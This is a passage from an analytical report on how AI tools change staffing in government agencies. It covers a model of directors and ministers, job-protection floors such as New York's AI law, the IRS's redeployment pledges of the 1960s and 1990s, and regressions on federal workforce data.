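The order of the steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps that must all happen before the work is finished. AI can do neighbouring steps in one run, called a chain, so the gain depends on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other. Suppose AI can do four of the steps in a claim, and a caseworker needs six minutes to check its work after each run. If the four steps are consecutive, she checks once. If human steps separate all four, she checks four times, which adds 18 minutes a claim. With the same AI doing the same tasks, the office then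 needs 90 people instead of 75.

An office can often fix this by reordering the work, for example by collecting every document before the interview instead of half before and half after. It may also give the AI a step that a person does slightly better, because interrupting the chain would do more harm than the small loss in quality. Demirer and colleagues find that gains can dip before they rise as AI improves. A small saving in the first year is therefore weak evidence that the office will still need most of its posts in the fifth.

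## How job protection, pay scales and politics alter the result

The example office needs 75 caseworkers once it has its AI tool, according to the posts equation. Whether it shrinks to 75 depends on a manager who may not want a smaller office, a minister who has to face the unions, and laws about whom the office can dismiss. Pieroni and Rossello Roig modelled these pressures with US federal agencies in mind. They conclude that agencies that can't cut protected clerks will use AI alongside their experts and employ more experts. It is reasonable to expect these agencies to use AI alongside their experts, but the prediction that they will employ more experts depends on an assumption that many government offices won't meet.

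### What the director and the minister want

The model has two decision-makers, an agency director and a political overseer such as a minister. The director chooses the number of routine staff (N_L), the number of experts (N_H) and the amount of AI (A) to make this total as large as possible:

Director's total = B(N_L + N_H + θA) + αQ − C − P(A)

B is what the director gains from running a large agency, such as influence and a better career. It grows more slowly as the agency gets bigger, because big agencies attract more auditors. θ is how much AI counts towards the agency's size, and is zero if the finance ministry counts only people. Q is the agency's output, α is how much the director cares about it, and C is the cost of staff and AI. P(A) is the trouble AI causes the director, such as hearings and bad press, and it rises faster as the agency uses more AI.

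The overseer has a different total:

Overseer's total = βQ − γC − R(A) − L(ΔN)

Voters reward good service (β) and dislike spending (γ). R(A) is resistance from unions, professional bodies and civil liberties groups. L(ΔN) is the political damage from visible staffing changes, whether increases or cuts. ΔN adds up the changes in each group, so replacing ten clerks with ten experts counts as a change of 20 even though the headcount stays the same.

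The overseer first sets a budget, a cap on AI and a minimum employment level for each kind of staff. The cap can't exceed what procurement rules, security checks and the agency's skills allow at the time. The director then does the best they can within those limits.

In the cost term, a group of N staff costs w × N^(1+η), where w is a fixed rate from the pay scale. The pay bill grows faster than staff numbers because larger organisations tend to employ more people on senior grades, and η measures how much faster. If η is 0.1, doubling the staff raises the pay bill by 114% instead of 100%. Because pay scales are fixed, the agency adjusts by changing staff numbers.

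### What AI does to each kind of work

The model has one production function for routine work and one for expert work:

Routine output = the smaller of K and (φ_L × N_L + φ_A × A)

Expert output = φ_H × N_H × (1 + σA)

K is the maximum amount of routine work the agency can complete, and φ_L, φ_A and φ_H are the output of one clerk, one unit of AI and one expert. The formula adds AI's output to the clerks' output, so with enough AI the agency could do all its routine work without clerks, unless it had to keep a minimum number of them. Pieroni and Rossello Roig write that routine work still needs some human oversight, but the formula doesn't include that requirement.

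In the expert formula, AI multiplies human output. If σ is 0.1, one unit of AI raises every expert's output by 10%. An office without experts gets no expert output, however much AI it buys.

Four propositions follow, according to the paper:

1. If the agency has more clerks than the floor requires and has not reached K, more AI means fewer clerks.
2. If the budget allows it and experts are above their own floor, more AI means more experts.
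3. If clerks are at their floor and the number of experts can grow, the median salary rises relative to the average, which the researchers call wage compression.
4. The overseer permits AI only if the first unit improves service by more than it costs, with enough left over to outweigh resistance and the upset of changing staff numbers. Agencies will therefore adopt less before elections, and tight budgets will speed up AI that saves money and slow down AI that doesn't.

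The first proposition holds only if each additional unit of routine output is worth less than the one before. In an office with a long backlog, where clearing the next claim is worth as much as clearing the last, the director has no reason to employ fewer clerks.

The third proposition doesn't always hold. Suppose an agency has 70 clerks on £30,000 and 30 experts on £80,000. The median salary is £30,000 and the average is £45,000, so the ratio of median to average is 0.67. If the agency hires 20 more experts, the median stays the same, the average rises to about £50,800 and the ratio falls to 0.59. The agency can meet every condition the article lists for the proposition, yet its pay becomes less compressed.

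### An office with a floor of 80 clerks

Suppose a tax office has 50 experts and 100 clerks, just enough clerks to do the routine work. Each AI system does the work of ten clerks and makes every expert 10% more productive. A union agreement requires the office to keep at least 80 clerks.

| AI systems | Clerks without a floor | Clerks with a floor of 80 | Spare routine capacity, in clerks | Output of the 50 experts, in experts before AI |
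| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 55 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 65 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 75 |

The minimum number of clerks makes no difference for the first two systems. From the third one on, the office can't lose any more clerks, so the only gain is what the experts produce.

Suppose a system costs £200,000 a year, a clerk £30,000 and an expert £50,000. The first two systems an office buys each save £300,000 in clerks' pay, so they cover their cost even without counting the benefit to experts. The third saves nothing in clerks' pay but adds five experts' worth of work. If the office values that work at the £250,000 it would cost to hire five experts, it buys the third system. If it values the work at half that, it buys only two.

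A floor can shift AI towards experts, or it can stop agencies from buying AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig's analysis allows for the second outcome, since they find that raising a binding floor for routine staff tends to reduce how much AI an agency adopts.

Limits on automation can matter more than job protections. If security rules let this office install only one system, it keeps 90 clerks whatever the union agreed, so the agreement is not what saved their jobs.

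### Whether AI leads to more experts

Pieroni and Rossello Roig assume in their production function that AI complements experts, so their second proposition isn't a finding about government offices. Their regressions can't test it either, because they measure how exposed an agency's occupations are to AI, not whether the agency uses it.

Even with that assumption, AI may not raise the number of experts. One more expert adds φ_H × (1 + σA) units of output. If AI makes every expert 1% more productive, an extra expert adds 1% more output, but the agency is already producing 1% more, so each further unit is worth ε per cent less. The value of hiring another expert therefore changes by about (1 − ε) per cent. The agency wants more experts if ε is below 1, the same number if ε is 1, and fewer if ε is above 1.

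Economists often set the value of output equal to its logarithm. One more unit is then worth 1 divided by total output, so ε is exactly 1. AI raises the new expert's productivity and lowers the value of each unit they produce by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

This table shows how many experts the tax office would want to employ if it had five systems that made each expert 50% more productive. It assumes that pay per expert stays constant and leaves out the director's preference for a larger office.

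| When expert output grows by 1%, one more unit is worth | Experts wanted (50 before AI) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% less | 75 |
| 1% less (logarithmic value) | 50 |
| 2% less | 41 |
| Nothing, because there is no more work to do | 33 |

The article's main text assumes only that extra expert output has a positive value that doesn't rise as output grows, and the first three rows all satisfy that. The formal proofs are in an online Appendix A. Without the director's taste for size, any proof that AI raises expert numbers needs an added condition that excludes the second and third rows. The article's claim that stronger augmentation "unambiguously" increases expert employment needs such a condition too, because with logarithmic value stronger augmentation has no effect on it.

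An office's place in the table depends on its work. A tax authority chooses how many audits to do, and it belongs near the top if the next audit still brings in nearly as much money as the last. An appeals office belongs near the bottom because it has to decide the appeals that arrive and gains nothing from deciding more. A department that does both could hire auditors and lose appeals officers in the same year.

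The director's preference for a larger agency can also increase the number of experts. When AI replaces clerks, the agency shrinks, and the director has more reason to hire other staff. This effect stops once clerk numbers reach the floor, because the agency no longer shrinks. If the finance ministry counts AI towards the agency's size, the director then has slightly less reason to hire. This is a problem for the paper, which relies most on expert hiring when clerk numbers are at the floor.

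### If AI can do expert work too

In the model, expert work means policy analysis, legal interpretation and complex casework, and current AI can do much of each. Suppose it can finish some expert cases alone, so that expert output becomes φ_H × N_H + ψA, where ψ is what one system completes without a person. If each system does the work of four experts and extra output is worth even slightly less than before, five systems reduce the number of experts the office wants from 50 to 30.

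Because of the floor on clerks' posts, the office ends up with 80 clerks and 30 experts, so routine posts rise from 67% of the total to 73%. An observer would see a shift towards routine work in the staffing figures, although AI had taken over both kinds of work. If the experts' posts were protected too, no posts would be cut, and the saving could only appear as more output or spare time.

The original formula makes good sense where the law requires a public employee to make each decision. AI can then prepare every case, but without staff there is no output. In the caseworker's week described earlier, AI could take 6 of her 16 non-routine hours and leave her 10, which would make her about 1.6 times as productive at that work. This fits the multiplying formula, but it again raises the question of how many more decisions are needed.

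The safer interpretation for an assessor is that a floor keeps clerks in their posts and gives experts better tools. Growth in the number of experts is a separate prediction that needs evidence of unmet demand for their work.

### What a floor looks like in law

The model represents job protection as a floor on the number of posts, but few real protections set such a number. Civil service law limits the dismissal of individual employees without guaranteeing a number of posts. A collective agreement may limit what work an employer can take away from union members, or require negotiation first. Ministers and employers also pledge not to make compulsory redundancies, but they can still cut posts through attrition or payoffs.

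New York State's Senate bill 8831 prohibits any use of an AI system that results in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of public employees, shortens their regular hours, lowers their pay or transfers their current duties to AI (New York State Senate, 2026). The rule already covered state agencies, and the bill extended it to counties, cities, towns and villages. The governor signed the bill on 13 February 2026 (BillTrack50, *NY S08831*, 2026).

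This rule sets no minimum number of staff. An agency that loses part of its budget can still cut posts, and any dispute would depend on whether AI was the reason for the cuts, which is often hard to establish.

The ban on transferring duties goes further than a floor because it covers experts as well as clerks and applies even if nobody loses an hour of work. If a lawyer summarises case files today and an AI tool summarises them tomorrow, an existing duty has arguably moved to AI. The model predicts a protected agency will put AI alongside its experts, but on a strict reading of the ban, New York's agencies can't do much of that.

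It is not yet known how strictly the law will be interpreted. *New York's LOADinG Act*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, argues that it blocks almost any productivity gain from AI. But it also reports that the key terms are undefined and that no court or labour board has yet published a decision under the law. In the 2025 amendment published by the New York State Senate, the definition of an AI system covers systems that may directly affect the public and excludes basic automation and rule-based systems with preset responses. Software like Trelleborg's, which followed fixed rules, might fall outside this definition, as might a drafting assistant if an employee remains responsible for the final text.

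Unions can also contest automation without such a law. In September 2025 the Civil Service Employees Association, a New York union, complained to the state's labour board that the Nassau County District Attorney's Office had moved case-input work to automated systems without negotiating, and that its members had lost overtime as a result. The union based its complaint on bargaining law and its contract, because the state's AI rules didn't yet cover counties. They now do, so a similar complaint could cite them too. The rule against shorter hours protects only regular hours, so it wouldn't help with lost overtime, but the ban on transferring duties might.

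### How governments change the rules

In the model, the overseer sets the floor, and real politicians do much the same. For example, the Dutch plan to shrink the government exempts police and defence, according to The Straits Times. The government that sets a floor can later change it, and so can its successor.

New York has rewritten its rules three times since December 2024. The first version protected current staff and also barred agencies from giving AI future duties that employees would ordinarily perform. The legislature deleted that ban two months later, before it took effect. In a statement quoted by PEF (2025), another of the state's public employee unions, Governor Kathy Hochul said the changes clarified what agencies must disclose and protected rights under existing collective agreements. Later versions kept the protections for current staff and extended them to more employers.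 These protections expire on 1 July 2028, so a department planning its staffing for 2030 can't assume they will still apply.

Governments can also offer money for new working practices. Ireland wants to use a €5 billion public sector pay agreement to drive digital change, according to The Irish Times' *Government wants to use pay deal to drive digital transformation* (2026). The agreement also provides for new rosters, some covering a seven-day week. In Britain, by contrast, a union is making demands of the government. The Public and Commercial Services Union, which has about 170,000 civil servant members, was preparing a strike ballot in October 2026, and its demands included guarantees against compulsory redundancies (Kaye, 2026, *The Re:View 16 October 2026*). The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service voluntary and compulsory redundancy scheme leavers* (2026) counts voluntary and compulsory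 leavers separately, which gives a starting point for checking whether such a guarantee is being kept.

The Scottish Government plans to shrink partly through attrition. Joe Griffin, the head of its civil service, says some roles, including leadership positions, will not be refilled when people leave (Civil Service World, *Scottish Government*, 2026). In an interview, he says he wants a smaller organisation and expects AI to take on some of its internal processes (Donaghy, *Agility of deployment*, 2026). He also expects unions to help shape the change.

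If 6% of clerks leave each year, the rate used earlier, a tax office that has promised not to dismiss anyone would take more than 11 years to go from 100 clerks to 50. At 10% a year, it would take less than seven. The pledge limits job cuts to the rate at which people leave, but the employer can raise that rate with payoffs or an unattractive relocation.

Political decisions cut government jobs much faster in the United States. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, led by Elon Musk, set off mandatory attrition targets, layoff plans and a hiring freeze. Government Executive (2026) counts 348,219 people who left federal employment and 116,912 who joined, a net loss of about 231,000. Freezes and targets like these don't depend on how many hours AI saves. Fenizia and Makridis (2026), in *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, found that the fall in federal employment persisted,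 and that federal employees' engagement and job satisfaction also fell. Pieroni and Rossello Roig describe job protections as preventing immediate cuts, but their data on the federal workforce end in 2024, and those protections did not prevent these cuts.

They would rather see governments lower floors gradually, as AI proves itself. In their formula, each successful adoption reduces the floor by a fixed proportion:

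New floor = original floor × e^(−φ × number of successful adoptions)

If φ is 0.1, a floor of 80 clerks falls to 72 after one success, 59 after three and 49 after five. Keeping the floor high at first stops managers from cutting staff before the technology works, as HM Revenue & Customs mistakenly did with its helplines. It may also reduce resistance, since staff with secure jobs have less reason to oppose a new tool.

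The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a success. Each success reduces the staff's job protection, so clerks who know how to fix a tool would lose some of their own security by fixing it. Managers have the opposite incentive, to declare success early. An outside auditor could judge success from error rates and waiting times, but those measures have to be agreed on before the tool is introduced.

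### Protection for staff and for applicants

A minimum number of posts keeps some jobs open to new applicants, while a rule that protects current staff can leave applicants with none. Once the tax office with a floor of 80 clerks reaches that number, it has to replace everyone who leaves, which is about five people a year if 6% leave annually. If the office has only promised not to dismiss its current clerks, it can leave every vacancy empty until it gets down to 50, and it may advertise no clerical jobs for a decade.

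Most real protections are of the second kind, so agencies hire fewer people instead of cutting staff. New York's rule similarly protects existing duties and the employees who perform them, but since the 2025 deletion an agency can give a new programme's work to AI from the first day.

The effect on applicants, who have no union to represent them, can be large. In the United States, federal hiring fell by 55.6%. If it had continued at the earlier pace, about 146,000 more people would have joined.

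Protected agencies may also find it politically easier to buy AI than to recruit. Pieroni and Rossello Roig expect agencies at their staffing floors to buy AI instead of hiring more staff when budgets are tight, a response they call defensive complementarity.

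## When governments promised to move staff whose work was automated

An employer that can't or would rather not dismiss the clerks whose work it automates can promise to move them into other jobs. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), made this promise when it computerised around 1960 and again in 1990. The first promise had good early results. Under the second, the IRS moved thousands of people out of jobs that still needed doing, then dropped the promise when its budget shrank.

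### The first computers

In the early 1960s, clerks in 62 IRS district offices processed tax returns and kept taxpayers' accounts. The agency planned to put every account into a single file on magnetic tape in West Virginia and open nine regional centres to prepare the data. In evidence to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment* (1962), it estimated that this would remove about 6,000 of the 12,000 permanent posts in the affected district work. The new centres would employ about 8,000 permanent staff, so the plan would create more posts than it removed. But with only nine centres for 62 districts, most clerks would not have had one nearby.

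The IRS spread the change over three years in each district, moving 10% of the work in the first year, 15% in the second and 25% in the third. It tried to move clerks to other jobs before their work moved. Temporary staff did the remaining work, which kept permanent vacancies open for clerks who would need them later. Managers interviewed each affected employee and recorded their skills. The Civil Service Commission, which set federal hiring rules, let the agency waive formal qualifications for capable staff who could learn a new job, and some people who lost their posts could retire early. There was also a film, *ADP and You*, named after automatic data processing, the term then used for computing.

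Atlanta was the pilot region, and its districts had to cut 530 permanent posts. By June 1962, 18 months after the regional centre opened, they had cut about 260 of them without dismissing anyone or forcing anyone to transfer. If Atlanta followed the national timetable, only about a third of the work due to move had moved by then, so the districts were cutting posts faster than they were losing work, as the agency intended.

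That is the agency's own account. *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers the first stages of the changeover. A Bureau of Labor Statistics (1964) bibliography describes it as a case study of the Atlanta region, based on IRS documents and interviews with employees, supervisors, managers and union officials. It was done too early to show what happened to the 6,000 posts, since the conversion was due to run until 1967.

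The most complete count of outcomes covers the whole Treasury Department, including the IRS. Between July 1956 and June 1962, 3,000 to 3,500 Treasury employees worked in operations that computers changed.

| What happened to them | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved into the new computer operations | 30% | 900 to 1,050 |
| Moved to other jobs | 46% | 1,380 to 1,610 |
| Resigned, retired or left in other ordinary ways | 14% | 420 to 490 |
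| Lost their jobs involuntarily | 10% | 300 to 350 |

About three-quarters stayed on, which is a good result. But the department dismissed 300 to 350 people and hired 1,200 others for computer jobs. The department says little about who the dismissed staff were or why it could not place them.

Some of the new work was as routine as the work it replaced. About 40% of the permanent staff in computer operations typed data onto cards as keypunch operators or supervised those who did. The department also employed 1,000 to 2,000 temporary operators. A clerk who moved into computer work could have ended up with a narrower job than before.

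The Treasury also had an easier task than a government would have if it brought AI into every office at once. Computers affected less than 5% of its 84,000 civilian staff over six years, or 500 to 600 people a year. If only 6% of the whole workforce left each year, about 5,000 posts would open, nearly ten for each displaced person.

### Too few vacancies in 1992

In 1990, as it prepared to replace its computers again, the IRS pledged that no permanent employee would lose their job or grade because of the modernisation, and that displaced staff could retrain. It later expected the programme to cost $23 billion and remove more than 24,000 jobs.

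The pledge was first tested on a large scale in 1992, with software that finds people who report less income than their employers and banks say they paid them. The IRS decided to do this work at six of its ten service centres, which process returns. At the other four, almost 1,900 people lost their work, most of them tax examiners and clerks. According to *Tax Systems Modernization* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, a two-year freeze on permanent hiring had left many posts empty, but not enough for all the displaced staff. About 18 months after the moves began, 16% of them, some 300 people, were waiting for a new job.

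The IRS had also started moving people before agreeing on rules with the National Treasury Employees Union. The union protested, and after an arbitrator's ruling, some employees who had already moved faced another move. GAO found that the agency was reassigning staff without knowing how many people it would need or what skills its current employees had.

### The 1993 agreement

The IRS and the union then wrote a standard procedure, which they signed in November 1993. It applied to jobs that would survive the modernisation, and the IRS had to fill each vacancy in this order:

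1. Take volunteers at the same grade from the local area, those with the longest federal service first.
2. If there are too few, take volunteers from further away.
3. If there are still too few, either transfer the least senior local staff or open the job to competition across the agency.
4. Hire from outside only when no eligible employee applies.

GAO's *Tax Administration* (1997) traced most of the later trouble to two features of this agreement. One was that nearly everyone at the service centres (47,317 of 50,580 people) could use it, whether their jobs were due to go next year or in six years. The union had refused a narrower list because the IRS hadn't yet decided which jobs would remain. That was reasonable, but it let people leave posts that the agency still had to fill.

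The other was seniority. The IRS was setting up telephone units to sort out problems with taxpayers' accounts. Staff who already did this by letter needed little more than practice on the phone, but under the agreement, a mail handler with longer service came ahead of them. The agency couldn't sensibly use its power to transfer people either, because it had to start with the newest employee, who was the least likely to have done similar work.

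Then Congress paid for more than 6,000 new posts in enforcement and customer service for the 1995 fiscal year. By that September the IRS had filled 5,470 of them, 79% with existing employees. Many came from the divisions that process paper returns, where the agency didn't expect large job losses until 1997 or later. The paper kept arriving, so the IRS had to hire. These are the movements of permanent staff in those divisions between January 1994 and January 1996, added up from GAO's staffing data:

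| Permanent staff in returns processing | Number |
| --- | --- |
| At the start | 18,282 |
| Left the IRS | −4,660 |
| Moved to other IRS work | −3,054 |
| Came from other IRS work | +782 |
| Changed from temporary or fixed-term to permanent (net) | +1,556 |
| New to the IRS | +3,886 |
| At the end | 16,792 |

The agency moved 3,054 people out of jobs it expected to abolish and hired 3,886 people into those jobs. The new hires were also permanent staff, so the pledge covered them and they could ask to move too.

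The largest row is for people who left the IRS. A quarter of the permanent staff left in two years without anyone redeploying them. With that much turnover, the agency could have shrunk these divisions considerably just by waiting and using fixed-term staff to cover the work until the new machines arrived. It tried this in 1994, when it hired most new staff on fixed terms. But federal rules limited those terms to four years, and officials said that wasn't long enough to keep the paper operation running.

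The offer to move also led some offices to close earlier than planned. Employees at 29 telephone sites became eligible in 1993, and 27 of the sites weren't due to close until October 1999. Eleven of the 29 closed years early because so many people had left. The Brooklyn site had 240 staff in January 1994 and closed that October, after at least 76 of them had taken other IRS jobs.

### What happened to the work

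The 1995 tax season went badly. Data transcribers' accuracy fell from 95.84% to 93.93%, which means their error rate rose by nearly half. Overtime in returns processing rose by 40%. In one district, the team that handles the hardest taxpayer problems went from closing 0.5 cases per staff hour to 0.2. In the posts equation, that raises the staff hours per case from two to five, with no change in the technology.

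Of the 24 supervisors GAO interviewed who had lost staff, 18 said their unit completed less work and 10 said service to taxpayers had suffered. The 24 supervisors had lost 412 people in total, and none of the vacated posts had been abolished by then. Of the 30 supervisors who had gained staff, 10 reported less output and 16 reported more or no change.

Redeployment probably caused only part of the decline. More people filed on paper that year, and the scanners for the shortest tax form couldn't cope with the volume, so staff typed in the data by hand. The union correctly complained that the auditors hadn't compared the agreement with any alternative. The auditors thought any estimate of what would have happened under different rules would be too speculative. A fairer test would have compared centres that lost many experienced staff with those that lost few, but the report doesn't include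 that comparison. Still, two internal IRS studies also attributed the decline to the loss of experience, and one estimated that processing staff were 20% more productive in their second season than in their first.

The IRS defended its timing by saying that if it had given the new posts to outsiders, many more people would still have been in jobs due to be eliminated when the machines arrived. The staffing table undermines this defense, because the agency refilled most of those jobs and had only 1,490 fewer permanent staff in them after two years of moving people out.

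### What the staff who moved thought

GAO also interviewed 188 employees who had changed jobs, on average about 11 months after the move. Of these, 70% were satisfied with the new job and 17% were dissatisfied, mainly because of poor training, unrealistic targets, or long hours on the phone or at a screen. Among the supervisors who had gained staff, 26 of 30 were satisfied with them. They rated 320 of their 346 new staff at least "fully successful", which was the lowest acceptable rating.

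These results show that many clerks can learn more demanding work, including people who had sorted mail or typed in data. The results are weaker evidence about staff who can't choose their new job. The agreement gave volunteers first pick, so most of those interviewed had probably asked for the job they were in. The auditors also used their own judgment to choose whom to interview, and say the results don't represent all IRS staff.

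In one district, 12 of 150 reassigned staff couldn't manage the new work and returned to their old posts. They could return because the agency had moved them before those posts disappeared. If an office waits until AI has taken over the work, it will need another arrangement for staff who don't succeed in their new posts, who made up 8% of those moved in this district.

### How the promise ended

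In December 1993, IRS officials expected the agency to have as many employees in 2001 as it had then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS to Overhaul Operations in Efficiency Move*. The promise to move staff depended on that forecast, since an agency that stays the same size can move people from one part to another. By January 1996, the IRS had shrunk from about 131,000 to 126,000 staff. Congress then cut its funding for 1996, and the agency expected even less for 1997. The IRS ended the agreement in August 1996 and began to plan layoffs.

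Two months later it cancelled the system that was supposed to scan paper returns and replace the people who typed them in. Staff still faced layoffs, but because of a budget cut rather than the automation the promise was meant to protect them from.

### Letting people go before the calls stop

HMRC, the UK tax authority, let 5,600 staff go in 2014-15 before calls to its helplines had fallen, whereas the IRS kept its experienced people but moved them too early. The National Audit Office reported in 2016 that HMRC's callers waited longer and that HMRC then had to recruit again.

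Rehiring doesn't restore the old service straight away. If phone advisers improve as fast as the IRS's processing staff did, an office needs 120 beginners to replace 100 people with a year's experience. Borrowing staff from other divisions is also much easier than getting help from people who have left for another employer. The IRS borrowed staff this way during the bad season of 1995, and the time they spent on processing rose by 19%.

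HMRC could have avoided this by lowering staff levels in stages, only as the work moved, as Atlanta did. That costs more at first, because the office pays for the new system and most of the old staff at the same time. A finance ministry that has already counted the saving will object, which is a good reason to settle the schedule before anyone announces a total.

### Checking a promise to move staff

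When a government says it will redeploy people whose tasks go to AI, an assessor should first ask who can move and when. GAO recommended limiting redeployment to staff whose jobs had changed substantially or were about to, and letting people who already did similar work go first. This would have prevented most of the IRS's double hiring. But staff then find out late, and those who can get a job elsewhere may leave before they do. A government can help by publishing a date for each group of posts and openly revising it when the software is late, as it was at the IRS.

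The promise also depends on funding for the new posts. In 1994 the IRS hoped to pay for new enforcement jobs from modernisation savings, arguing that the jobs would bring in more tax than they cost. It may well have been right, but it needed someone else's permission to create the posts. A benefits office can't make that argument, because its extra caseworkers bring in no revenue. If the example office has 25 caseworkers too many, keeping the promise requires 25 vacancies in an approved budget, at the same grade and within commuting distance. Vacancies elsewhere may also become scarce, since the neighbouring offices are probably buying the same AI.

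Training is most often the hidden cost of a redeployment plan. At one IRS centre, about half of a class of trainees came from unrelated jobs. They failed tests more than twice as often as the rest, and more than half of them were still learning under an instructor nearly four months after the classroom course, while their classmates had all finished within three months. Of the employees who answered GAO's question about basic skills, 29% said they needed help with skills such as maths, language or communication. Much of this took up working time in the agency's offices, and one division used 62% more training hours than its budget allowed.

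Suppose each of the 25 surplus caseworkers needs four months to learn a new job. Retraining them all would take about eight years of staff time, a third of what the office saves in the first year, not counting the instructors' time. If the office moves them too early and has to train 25 replacements as well, the training time doubles and the office saves no posts.

How much a promise protects staff when circumstances change depends on its wording. Either side could end the IRS agreement at any time. The pledge left out temporary and fixed-term staff, who numbered nearly 11,000 in March 1994, or about 8% of the workforce. It covered permanent seasonal employees, who numbered more than 23,000 at the 1993 peak, but guaranteed them only a job, not as many weeks of work as before. When the agency planned to shorten their season to make room for displaced colleagues, the union went to arbitration.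 The arbitrator held the IRS to its existing contract, under which seasonal employees' hours depended only on the available work and their place on a recall list.

It also matters which causes of job loss a promise covers. The IRS pledge covered jobs lost to modernisation. Like New York's AI law, it therefore still allowed cuts that the employer attributed to a lack of funds, even if funds were short because somebody had already counted on savings from the new system.

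## Looking for the effect in workforce data

GAO could trace what happened at the IRS because the agency kept records of who moved and where. Claims about a whole government usually rest on counts of staff by occupation or grade, which are cruder. The American counts go back through several generations of office machines.

### The decline of the federal clerk

Office machines did not shrink clerical work at first. Paschell and Willis (1958), in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*, reported that one American worker in seven held a clerical job, up from one in twenty in 1910. Yet one government office estimated that its computer could do in half an hour a year's worth of calculations by a person with a desk calculator. Clerical work kept growing alongside the computers of the 1960s. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, found that the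 clerical share of all US jobs rose from just under a tenth in 1940 to a fifth in 1980.

In the federal government, the share was falling well before that. A 2014 Washington Post story, *Clerical workers edge toward extinction*, puts clerical jobs at three-quarters of federal staff in 1950, a fifth by the mid-1980s and 4% in 2014. The 1950 figure probably uses a wider definition of clerical work, since the government also employed several hundred thousand manual workers. The later decline is well documented, including in the Office of Personnel Management's *Federal Workforce Overview* (2006) and in Elliott (2007), *Characteristics and Pay of Federal Civilian Employees*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office.

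| Year | Clerical share | Share of which staff | All federal civilian staff, without the Postal Service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 15.1% | Full-time permanent office staff | 2.07 million (1995) |
| 2004 | 7.1% | Full-time permanent office staff | 1.95 million |
| 2014 | 4% | All staff | 2.1 million |

Over the first of those decades, the "administrative" share rose from 33.2% to 40.7%. In federal statistics, this category covers jobs such as financial analyst, IT manager and air traffic controller, not clerks, and about half the people in it have a degree.

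Anyone extending this series has to stay with one source, because the Office of Personnel Management and the newspaper evidently count different groups of staff. The Office of Personnel Management counted 156,024 clerical employees in 2006, and the newspaper reported 87,153 for 2014. Combining these figures gives a fall of 44% in eight years, but the newspaper reported a loss of 40,000 jobs over the same period, or about 31%.

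### What automation explains

Automation caused some of the decline. The Office of Personnel Management called it the likely cause of the change between 1994 and 2004, but did not test this. Particular cases are more convincing because one can identify the system and the task it removed. The IRS needs fewer clerks to open paper returns now that most Americans file electronically, and the Federal Aviation Administration needs fewer assistants to scan accident reports now that it has put them online.

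Clerical work can also move to better-paid staff. An analyst who types her own memos and books her own travel is doing what a secretary used to do. The clerical share falls and the administrative share rises, even though part of the routine work is still being done.

Changes in total headcount have mostly had causes other than technology. Federal civilian employment outside the Postal Service fell by about 374,000 between 1990 and 2005, by Elliott's figures, and the Department of Defense accounted for 362,000 of that after the Cold War ended. Staff numbers in the rest of the government barely changed. The total grew from 1.86 million in late 2000 to 2.41 million in March 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Workforce* shows that the growth up to 2010 was mainly in defence, homeland security, health and veterans' services. TRAC (2001), a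 research centre at Syracuse University, found a surge in investigators, government lawyers and prison guards between 1975 and 2000. These increases came from political decisions and had little to do with computers.

Growth of this kind alone lowers the clerical share. If the government had kept every clerk it had in 2000 and hired only other staff since, the clerical share would still have dropped nearly a quarter by 2024.

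Contractors complicate the count further. Elliott cites an estimate by the researcher Paul Light that federal contracts and grants supported 8 million full-time jobs in 1996, several times the number on the government's own payroll. When an agency pays a firm to run its mail room, the clerks drop out of the federal statistics even though they may still be sorting the same mail.

The British figures are also distorted because the Civil Service has about a third more staff than in 2017. Ledingham and colleagues describe the two most junior grades, administrative assistant and administrative officer, as doing routine administration and front-line work. If no junior post had gone and all the extra staff had joined in higher grades, the junior share would still have fallen by a quarter. Grade is also a weaker guide to the work than occupation. Pay depends on grade, so a department that wants to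 keep a good administrative officer may have to promote her, and she can go on handling much the same cases.

### What the federal agency regressions measure

Pieroni and Rossello Roig, whose model of protected clerks and expanding experts appeared earlier, also looked for the pattern in real staffing records. They used FedScope, the government's public database of its employees, for 23 quarters from early 2019 to late 2024. Their measure of an agency's exposure is an average over its staff:

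Agency exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff × occupation's exposure score)

The exposure scores are from Felten and rate occupations by how closely AI relates to the abilities they need. Pieroni and Rossello Roig regressed the change in each agency's share of routine staff on the change in its AI exposure in the same quarter. They controlled for changes in average salary and headcount, and for anything that affected all agencies in that quarter.

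| One standard deviation more exposure (0.0718) goes with | Fewest controls | Most controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine share of staff | 2.2 points lower | 1.42 points lower |
| Expert share of staff | 2.0 points higher | 1.50 points higher |

The fuller set of controls adds changes in the staff's age, education, length of service and type of appointment. All four estimates are several times larger than their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio of median to average salary also rises by about 0.011. In an agency with an average salary of $90,000, that would bring the median about $970 closer to the average.

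Each occupation's score is fixed in this study. A claims examiner has the same score in 2019, when she had no AI, as in 2024, when she might have had a drafting assistant. An agency's exposure therefore changes only when its mix of occupations does, and giving AI to every member of staff would not by itself change it. Pieroni and Rossello Roig write that their analysis cannot identify the effects of deploying AI. About two-thirds of the quarters they study are also from before 2023, a period when hardly any federal employee could have used a chatbot like ChatGPT at work.

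So the regressions describe how two aspects of staffing move together. When an agency's staff shifts towards occupations with high scores, its routine share tends to fall.

### One fact seen twice

The falling routine share and the rising expert share are very nearly the same finding, although one looks like evidence of substitution and the other of complementarity. Pieroni and Rossello Roig count administrative, clerical and blue-collar staff as routine, and professional and technical staff as expert. If those words have their usual meaning in federal statistics, the only staff left over are in the "other" category, mainly police, guards and border agents. By Elliott's count, they made up about 4% of salaried full-time staff in 2005.

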